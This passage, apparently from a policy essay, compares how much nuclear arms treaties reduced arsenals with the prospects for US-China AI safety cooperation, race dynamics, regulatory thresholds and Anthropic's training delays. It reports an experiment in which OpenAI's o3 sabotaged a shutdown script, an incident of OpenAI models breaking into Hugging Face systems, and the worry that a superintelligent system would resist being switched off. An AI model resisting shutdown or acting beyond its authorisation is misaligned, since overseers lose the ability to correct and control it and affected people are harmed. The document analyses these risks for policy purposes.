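The best evidence that governments could disarm without a treaty comes from 1991. On 27 September, President Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. The Bush administration was worried about who would control thousands of similar Soviet weapons after the failed coup in Moscow that August. Gorbachev replied with comparable promises on 5 October, and neither government asked the other for inspections.

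In the summer of 1990, Bunn proposed a treaty to abolish nuclear artillery and another to remove every nuclear weapon from the sea except the long-range missiles on submarines. About a year later, Bush did most of this by announcement, without a treaty. Bunn had also explained that Washington no longer needed the weapons in Europe because, with the Warsaw Pact gone, the artillery and short-range missiles in West Germany could reach only East Germany and the new democracies beside it.

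Defenders of arms control can point out that Bush's announcement came eight weeks after he signed START I and that years of negotiation had made Gorbachev's promises more believable. This is plausible, but no nuclear treaty had ever covered the weapons involved, and the cuts were larger and faster than those START I required. The announced cuts are also hard to reconcile with the belief that governments will give up nuclear weapons only in exchange for a verified limit on the other side.

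Miller and Arbatov credit the cuts after the Cold War partly to unilateral reductions, but more to treaties. The treaties they list include START II and the 1997 framework for START III, neither of which took effect. No treaty required the United States to dismantle warheads. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country dismantled more than 1,000 a year on average in the 1990s, and only 69 in 2023.

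In at least one case, a treaty delayed reductions. From 1997 Congress barred the Clinton administration from reducing American forces below START I levels until START II entered into force, to give Russia a reason to ratify it. Congress lifted the restriction at the end of 2001, and the air force began retiring the MX missile the next year. START I's ceiling had in effect become a minimum, as critics on the left would have predicted, though Congress rather than the treaty had imposed that minimum.

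When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had long-range nuclear weapons on their territory. A 1992 protocol made all three parties to START I and committed them to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, a result that probably no unilateral cut could have achieved. They had strong reasons to give up the weapons anyway, including American money and Russian pressure, and Moscow kept the launch codes. But the protocol set out each party's obligations, and without it there could have been more nuclear states.

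The INF Treaty is the arms control agreement most likely to have removed weapons that would otherwise have been kept, because many of the 2,692 missiles it eliminated were nearly new. The Soviet collapse might have led to the retirement of some of them in the 1990s anyway, but probably not of all of them by June 1991, when the United States and the Soviet Union finished destroying them.

### The first ten months after New START

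New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States and Russia had planned their modernization programmes assuming that neither would exceed the treaty's limits. That suggests the treaty shaped their plans, although its negotiators had also chosen limits that suited existing plans.

The two governments could now add warheads to missiles that have room for them. In the table, the deployed figures come from Kristensen and colleagues, and most estimates of what each country could add come from the Federation.

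| Force | Deployed warheads, early 2026 | What it could add | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American land-based missiles | 400 | Up to 400 | Years for a full increase |
| American submarines | About 970 | 400 to 500, realistically | Many months |
| American bombers | About 300, stored at their bases | Enough to bring the total to 800 | Days or weeks |
| Russian land-based missiles | About 892 | About 400 | Several years |
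| Russian submarines | About 704 | 200 to 300, perhaps more later | Months |
| Russian bombers | About 200, stored at their bases | Hundreds available to load | Hours or days for loading |

A month before the treaty expired, Knox (2026) warned in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* that the two countries could field hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. The Federation agrees that nearly doubling is possible but thinks a maximum increase highly unlikely. Submarine commanders, for example, want some missiles to carry only a few warheads so that they can fire a small number.

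Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep New START's central limits for a year if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea. Kristensen and colleagues cite a statement in which Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, rejected the offer and called the treaty a "bad deal", but Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, says Washington never formally answered. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia says it will stay within the limits as long as the United States does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. By August, a source had told Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in further proposals.

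Neither country is known to have exceeded the old limits so far. Lewis wrote in November that both were still below 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but he used the last totals they exchanged, from September 2022. The number of warheads is much less certain. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,596 on its missiles alone, 46 more than the treaty's total limit, but also write that Russia appears to remain below the limits. Their margin of error is evidently too large to detect the kind of change at issue.

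Some recent increases have nothing to do with the end of New START. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) put the number of deployed warheads worldwide about 100 higher in January 2026 than a year before, mainly because they had revised their estimate for Russia. January was also a month before the treaty expired.

Production problems may be restraining Russia and the United States more than diplomacy is. Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, was due to enter service in 2018, and its test in May 2026 was the first known success in four years. The replacement for the American Minuteman missile is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original cost. But both countries could still put spare warheads on existing missiles, so production problems don't fully explain their apparent restraint.

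American decisions give mixed evidence on whether buildups would have been larger without arms control. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with New START, four on each submarine, with work to begin after 1 March 2026. But according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), a Pentagon strategy review would put less emphasis on destroying enemy nuclear forces. That would weaken the case for more long-range weapons, though the review favours more options for using short-range ones.

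China complicates any comparison of buildups with and without arms control. It has never accepted numerical limits, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that its arsenal grew from 600 to 620 warheads during 2025. By January 2026 it had more launchers for land-based long-range missiles than either the United States or Russia. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, who argued that New START's limits were "no longer relevant" when one nuclear power was expanding so fast. Any American buildup in the 2030s may be a response to China, which could also be why New START ended.

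Lewis proposes that the United States, Russia and China pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, and he thinks the pledge could be its first subject. None of the three would have to cut anything, since he puts China at about 492, or 642 if it filled all its silos. Lewis argues that limits should be set before governments program increases, because increases are hard to stop afterwards. If he is right, the pledge's only effect would be to prevent some future weapons orders, and it would look worthless by the usual test because the limit is above all three countries' current forces.

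START I expired in December 2009, and New START did not enter into force until February 2011. Neither the United States nor Russia used this earlier fourteen-month gap between treaties to build up, but unlike today, both expected a new treaty and the looser Moscow Treaty still applied.

### Estimates for each agreement

The table gives a judgement on each agreement's effect on numbers, compared with what the two countries would probably have had without it. It includes the 1991 initiatives for comparison.

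| Agreement | Likely effect on numbers | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ABM Treaty: missile defences | Fewer interceptors, especially from the 1980s; little effect on the American system in the 1970s, which Congress would have kept small | Moderate |
| ABM Treaty: long-range warheads | Possibly a smaller increase on both sides, but not enough to stop Soviet growth | Low |
| SALT I: launchers | Up to a few hundred fewer Soviet submarine launchers; no visible effect on American ones | Low to moderate |
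| SALT I: warheads | Little or no reduction | Moderate |
| SALT II | Small; a few older American submarine missiles retired early, and perhaps fewer warheads on the SS-18 | Moderate for launchers, low for warheads |
| End of American observance of SALT II, 1986 | A few more bombers with cruise missiles; no general buildup | Moderate to high |
| INF Treaty | 2,692 missiles destroyed, most of which would probably have stayed in service for some years | High |
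| START I | Faster and more orderly cuts in long-range forces, many of which the Soviet collapse would have caused anyway | Moderate on direction, low on size |
| 1991 initiatives | Thousands of short-range weapons withdrawn without a treaty | High that no treaty required it; low on how much earlier talks helped |
| New START | Fewer American launchers; little effect on Russian ones | Moderate |
| End of New START, 2026 | No confirmed increase after ten months | Low, because there are no inspections and most increases would take longer |

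## Competing on AI capabilities while cooperating on safety

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), but neither has accepted a limit on how capable its systems may become. Some researchers and company heads want to build on this arrangement. In the fullest version of their strategy, rivals would keep developing stronger systems but share research on controlling them, warn each other about accidents and prohibit a few uses, such as making biological weapons. Where the systems have military uses, this safety cooperation meets Schelling and Halperin's definition of arms control.

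### What the two governments have announced

The latest talks grew out of a trade negotiation. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York shortly before a summit in Washington. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024.

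Donald Trump publicly downplayed the talks. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. A few hours later, Xi Jinping stood next to him at the White House and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

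The White House published the summit's results late on 25 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that they included a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, due to meet again by November, and a communication channel for incidents. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. *Urgent* (2026), a report on the agreement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, still uses "artificial intelligence". In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, but sees no major breakthroughs at the summit.

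Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account repeated Xi's phrase about human control. Bessent was more specific, saying that the leaders had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

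Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The narrower version would allow a commander to order an attack and leave drones to choose the individual targets. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so how much the Shenzhen agreement added depends on which version the two leaders meant.

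Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between keeping that lead and the military understanding, which he said had "nothing to do with competition".

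| Part of the strategy | Announced by early December 2026 | Still undefined or missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular talks | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with a round due in November | The agenda, and whether the November round took place |
| Warnings about incidents | A communication channel | Which incidents count and what each side must disclose |
| Prohibitions | Human involvement in major military action, according to Bessent | A definition of "major" and a way to check |
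| Joint safety research | No joint programme | Everything |
| Limits on capabilities | None | Everything |

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December in Miami. So far they have mostly agreed to keep talking, which requires neither country to give up any competitive advantage. A channel for communicating about AI incidents could still be valuable if, for example, an AI system in one country escaped its operators' control and attacked computers in the other, because the victim would otherwise have to guess whether the attack was deliberate.

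### Each side's suspicion of the other's safety proposals

Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow development as an attempt to hold China back. Some people in the Chinese industry think they feel the dangers less because their systems are less advanced. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, responded to an American warning about the dangers of advanced systems by wondering whether Chinese AI was good enough to run into the type of risk that worried American companies, and suggesting that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace".

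Other governments worry about who will write the rules. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as criticism of American chip export controls. Pakistan's statement also resembles India's old complaint that the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted every country except those that already had nuclear weapons.

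The heads of two American AI companies had asked the same council for international rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg observes that the extensive testing and verification the companies favour would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to carry out.

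Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, told the council that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. He cited an incident from that summer, when OpenAI's models broke into his company's systems. His staff tried to defend themselves with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. A rule restricting open models for safety reasons could have made this incident worse.

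### Why joint research might succeed where limits fail

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues in detail against racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It warns that the United States could lose such a race or provoke a war, but its main concern is that humans could lose control of the winning system. Developers train an AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. A superintelligent system with the wrong goal would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

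They nevertheless doubt that limits on AI would work. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and governments might not accept enough monitoring to verify a restriction. Over time, better algorithms could let developers build superintelligence on widely available computers. An international agency or a single international project would face some of the obstacles that defeated the Baruch Plan for atomic energy in the 1940s.

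Joint research on safety might still succeed, because "no state has an interest in its rivals losing control" of superintelligence. A government that gives up a missile may later want it back for a war, but if it shares a reliable method of controlling AI and its rival uses it, both are safer. Even a government that expects to lose the race would benefit from sharing, since the winner would be more likely to know how to control what it builds. Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as a first step. They add that a country could publish its results without waiting for an agreement.

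The precedent cited for such cooperation is the permissive action link, a lock that hinders the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. During the Cold War, the United States shared information about these locks with the Soviet Union while both countries were building more weapons. So a government can want a hostile rival's weapons to be safer. Gray's paradox does not rule this out, because a lock takes no weapon away from anyone. But a lock is separate from the warhead and doesn't make it more destructive, whereas research on controlling an AI can make the AI more useful.

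Rendall and colleagues argue that an all-out race would divert money and time from safety work, encourage secrecy and make joint safety research much harder. They therefore do not recommend competing at full speed and relying on such research to make it safe. The two halves of that strategy conflict, because how much the two sides can cooperate depends on how hard they are competing.

They hope that the race is not yet fully under way. They write that China does not talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese drive for superintelligence almost entirely to "US-associated actors". Evidence from this autumn weakens their case. Washington has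 tightened its controls again, and Xu's remark suggests that at least one important Chinese company wants to catch up faster. Neither shows that the Chinese government is aiming for superintelligence.

Rendall and his co-authors also warn that apparent success in controlling early AI systems could make governments and companies complacent. They compare this to nuclear weapons, arguing that the absence of nuclear war has led people to behave as if deterrence will work forever. Forsberg similarly observed that the public relaxed once the superpowers were talking. But the warning in Rendall's paper is about technical success, and the paper does not apply it to diplomacy or cite Forsberg or Myrdal.

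### Winning first, or denying China the means to compete

Some people see the danger of losing control of AI as a reason to race. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a large American lead would let Washington use part of that lead for safety work at the critical moment and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack first to prevent an American victory. They say it also assumes that an American government would use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

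*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. A government races because it expects superintelligence to give it decisive power over its rivals. If it is right, those rivals have good reason to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeds, and the developers have reason to cut corners to finish first. The winning government could also use that power against its own citizens. If superintelligence would bring only a modest advantage, there is much less reason to race.

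In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States has no choice but to compete. Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Like Dodge's study of nuclear treaties, the article draws on Gray, paraphrasing him to say that "tech-races are about politics". Dodge and Hochberg think Washington and Beijing want incompatible world orders, and that each will use AI to get the one it wants. They also cite *House of Cards*, in a section that they say was largely written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

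Skeptics expect China to cheat on any agreement, because American courts and agencies would enforce the rules on American companies while the Communist Party would prevent enforcement in China. China is also behind in the most advanced models and in the chips needed to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. Beijing suspects that Americans want to slow AI down to keep China behind. Either side could be right, depending on the terms. A freeze on capabilities would preserve the American lead, as the Soviet Union said of the American nuclear freeze proposal in 1964. Rules that slowed only the most advanced developers would help China catch up.

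Their case is stronger on verification. The same AI model can switch from writing a legal brief to drafting a fraudulent email or helping design a protein, with no "inspectable change in inventory". An inspector who found a missile in a silo would know what it was for, but one who found a data centre would learn very little about what its owners were doing with it.

Dodge and Hochberg instead propose that the United States and its allies deny China chips, manufacturing tools, rented computing power, software and skilled people. They cite estimates that these advantages will last five to ten years, and think good controls could make them last the full ten. They admit that some restricted technology gets past the present controls. Singapore has charged three men who allegedly misrepresented the destination of AI servers, and at least eleven Chinese organizations sought to use restricted chips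 through cloud services.

This recommendation is hard to reconcile with the argument against verification. They write that computing time, trained models and engineering talent are not amenable "to inspections or ceilings", yet their own policy requires the United States to know where the chips are and who is using them. If it can track chips well enough to keep them from China, it could use some of the same methods to check an agreement about large data centres. If it cannot, the denial policy will fail too. They could answer that denial is useful even if it only slows China down, while a treaty that China partly evades would leave the United States worse off than no treaty. That distinction is fair, but it makes verifying AI agreements difficult, not impossible.

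The critics' objections apply more to limits than to safety cooperation. China could gain by secretly exceeding a limit, but it would not gain in the same way by cheating on an incident channel. It could still keep quiet about an accident. The critics' comparison with Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, does apply to safety cooperation. Some of the technology and some of the people trained under that programme ended up in weapons programmes. On this view, a joint laboratory for AI safety would teach China things it could use for other purposes.

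Dodge and Hochberg take loss of control seriously. They describe a 2025 Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. Dodge and Hochberg conclude from this that controlling the spread of advanced AI is "incredibly important". But keeping chips from China would not prevent a similar failure in an American laboratory, and they also recommend going "as quickly as possible".

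### The case for a halt

Advocates of a halt think that safety cooperation without limits leaves the main danger in place. Rendall and colleagues cite several of their proposals. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. In *Close the Gates*, Anthony Aguirre urges people not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title means that it would not matter which country built it.

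If they are right, the incident channel has a serious weakness. Governments can learn only from accidents they survive, and Rendall and colleagues themselves think the only chance to stop a hostile AI would come before it became superintelligent. Warnings about smaller failures would help only if somebody then stopped development, and nothing the United States and China have announced requires either to stop.

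A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose that researchers need ten years to learn how to control a superintelligent system if they work separately, but only seven if they share their results. Suppose also that a race produces such a system in four years, while slower development produces one in eight.

| | Years before superintelligence | Years of safety work needed | Result |
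| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race, separate research | 4 | 10 | Six years too late |
| Race, shared research | 4 | 7 | Three years too late |
| Slower development, separate research | 8 | 10 | Two years too late |
| Slower development, shared research | 8 | 7 | Ready one year early |

With these numbers, sharing research during a race helps but does not prevent the disaster. If the problem were half as hard, researchers would need five years separately and three and a half together, and sharing would prevent the disaster even in a race. Someone who thinks control is a fairly ordinary engineering problem can therefore reasonably support competing on capabilities while cooperating on safety, but those who think it is very hard, or that nobody knows how hard it is, have a strong reason to want more time as well as cooperation.

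Gaining more time requires an agreement that governments can check, which again raises the problem of verification. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which draws warnings for AI from nuclear arms control, begins in early 1963, when the American and Soviet positions on a complete test ban differed by a single number. The two governments never closed the gap, and that summer they settled for a partial ban that still allowed underground tests, the hardest kind to detect. Supporters of a halt could fear that governments will likewise prohibit what is easy to define in AI and let the development of more capable systems continue.

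A halt might also be temporary even if everyone obeyed it. If better algorithms eventually make superintelligence possible on ordinary computers, as Rendall and colleagues expect, restrictions on large data centres will stop working. Researchers would have to find a way to control such a system before then, and they would have a better chance if those in America and China worked together.

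## How far the nuclear critiques apply to AI

The United States and China have agreed to no limit on AI capabilities, so nobody can test the nuclear critiques on an AI treaty. The evidence so far comes from national laws, company promises and forecasts. Some of the mechanisms the critics describe are much easier to find in this evidence than others.

### Thresholds as targets

AI laws contain thresholds that look like treaty ceilings. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and California adopted the same threshold in a 2025 law.

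A company may exceed these thresholds if it then carries out the required tests or files the required reports, so it has no reason to feel obliged to build up to them, as Gerald Ford did after Vladivostok. A developer is more likely to be tempted to stay just below a threshold. Proving that this had happened would require knowing the developer's plans from before the law, which companies rarely publish.

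The evidence is better that capabilities can grow in ways the thresholds do not count. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by using more computing power while it worked on a question. A limit based on training does not count that computing power, much as the SALT I limits on launchers did not count extra warheads. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. But OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to build o1, so the thresholds probably did not cause the change. SALT I likewise did not start the American move to MIRVs, which was already under way.

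Many developers have also published safety frameworks. These list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will add once a model has those abilities. Here too, the company is allowed to cross the threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so the least careful competitor could lower the standard for everyone.

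Tests are the part of AI safety most likely to become targets for developers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns of "benchmark-chasing", in which a hard test encourages developers to work on raising their scores. This is useful if the test measures safety, but a test of a dangerous ability could show someone who wants that ability how close they are to getting it.

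Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would set a true ceiling on the computing power that companies use for AI research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) prefers this to blocking models that reach a capability threshold without better safeguards. A cap could hardly cause much growth in computing power, since the leading companies already want all they can get. The greater danger is that negotiators would set it too high to matter, as they did with New START's limits on Russian missiles and bombers.

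### What rivals could safely study together

Critics of Atoms for Peace said that civilian cooperation had helped weapons programmes. Bucknall and colleagues examined the same danger in cooperation on AI safety research. For each of four areas, they asked whether cooperation would advance AI in general, help a rival in particular, expose other secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
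| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification: ways to check claims about AI systems and computing | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations: tests of what systems can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

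**Verification.** A method for confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model would not improve the model. The two sides could agree beforehand on what the method may reveal, as the parties to the Open Skies Treaty did when they limited the resolution of cameras on surveillance flights. But inspectors checking compliance in a data centre might also learn about its hardware and security, the trade-off Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections. A partner could also hide a flaw in the jointly developed method and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

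**Protocols** mostly record what both sides already know, so they reveal little. One possible protocol would set a common definition of an "AI incident", which the new channel between Washington and Beijing still lacks. The main danger is political, because states and companies have used standards bodies to favour their own technology, although Bucknall and colleagues consider Chinese misuse of these bodies the exception.

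A shared computing centre would let researchers study large models that they could not otherwise afford to run, but its users could also train harmful systems on it. Software for running tests is safer to share. The UK AI Safety Institute and a Singaporean foundation each built such software, and an international network of safety institutes used both in a trial.

Testers evaluating whether a model can do something dangerous have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques they use can improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" produced much better answers, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge may also require secret information. Testing whether a model produces false or biased content raises fewer problems.

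These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the study does not estimate how much good cooperation in each area would do. The four areas also exclude methods for making an AI system do what its developers intend, which is the research that Rendall and colleagues most want rivals to share. Bucknall and colleagues mention one such method, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, as an example of safety work that also improved performance. The lock designs that the United States shared with the Soviet Union were easier to share because they were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

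Some cooperation already happens without government agreements. Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

### Cover and public pressure

Anthropic is the best place to look for evidence that safety commitments made faster development acceptable, because its founders justified building powerful AI partly on safety grounds. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes the strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a company that adopts good safety practices attracts staff and customers, and its competitors copy the practices. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

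In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that this leads others to join both races. Mowshowitz thinks the safety standard at the top is still far too low to make this worthwhile.

Amodei's own account gives the charge some support. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of its responsible practices, so its safety commitments helped it hire people who might otherwise have hesitated to work on advanced AI. Some of them might have done the same work at a competitor with fewer safeguards. Nobody can say whether the commitments sped up AI development overall without knowing how many of these people would otherwise have stayed out of the field.

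The American government has relied much less on safety talk to justify AI development. Cold War officials presented new missiles as stabilizing, but the Trump administration has often argued openly for speed over safety. It rescinded Biden's order, including the reporting rule, soon after taking office. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people want. They think talk of a race with China gives companies a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. That would reverse the charge made by critics of arms control, who said that safety talk excused the competition.

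The record since 2023 also counts against the idea that commitments make the public complacent. Eoin McNamara's *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how the Biden administration began with voluntary guidelines, which experts criticized as too weak. Their criticism contributed to the binding rules of October 2023. Trump's election, rather than public complacency, ended those rules.

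Companies' own staff were not satisfied with their safety frameworks either. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Forsberg's observation that Americans relaxed once the superpowers were talking may still apply to AI. Washington and Beijing announced their AI dialogue only in September 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the dialogue will weaken demands for limits.

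### The modelled effect of Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the announcement, which StanislavKrym (2026) reposted on the LessWrong forum in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei said that the company wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

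The median estimate in Lifland's group was that dangerous capabilities would arrive 2 to 3 days later as a result, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The delay is only about a twentieth of the six weeks because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project modelled both waiting periods. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

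| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
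| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

A wait applies to each new model, so the delays add up. But each wait delays progress by less than its full length because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If research with the old model goes 80 percent as fast as it would with the new one, a 60-day wait sets progress back 12 days, and ten such waits set it back 120 days. Continuing to work with the old model parallels the nuclear critique that effort moves into whatever an agreement leaves unlimited.

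In September, Amodei (2026) had suggested a much larger benefit, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to improve alignment. The modelled 126 days is about a third of one year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) had compared the pacing in the September essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström changed the lower speed to 85.

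All these estimates come from one family of models and depend heavily on its assumptions. One assumption concerns how much AI already speeds up its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that the testing organization METR thinks Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, but would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Another assumption concerns how quickly AI learns to judge whether a promising research result will be useful outside the laboratory. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the model in which AI gets better at this slowly. Changing that one assumption moved the forecast date for AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a 20-month delay that is far longer than any of the proposed waiting periods.

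The results are still useful for comparing measures. They suggest that a single delay in training does little to slow a company if its research continues, and that a repeated delay does more. They do not show whether the six weeks were worthwhile, since Amodei's stated aims were security and alignment. A company that used the time to stop another country from stealing its model might reduce the danger considerably with little delay. Schelling similarly objected to judging arms control by the number of weapons.

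Outsiders also need to know what would have happened without the announcement. One LessWrong commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought the announcement was more than a delay, because the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Anthropic has now accepted independent evaluators working inside the company, who could help settle such questions if they can see its plans as well as its models.

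### Gray's paradox and the fear of losing control

Gray thought that hostile states would refuse any limit that mattered. Unlike missiles, AI may give them a reason to accept one, because an uncontrolled superintelligent system could harm the country that built it as badly as its enemies. Two governments can share this interest without trusting or liking each other. But each also fears that the other will win, which gives it a reason to refuse limits.

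Suppose a government counts the harm from losing control of AI as 100 and the harm from a rival's victory as *D*. Slowing down together would cut the chance of losing control by *a*, but it would raise the chance of a rival's victory by *b* because the rival might cheat. The government should slow down if 100*a* exceeds *bD*. The table uses invented values, with *b* at 20 percentage points.

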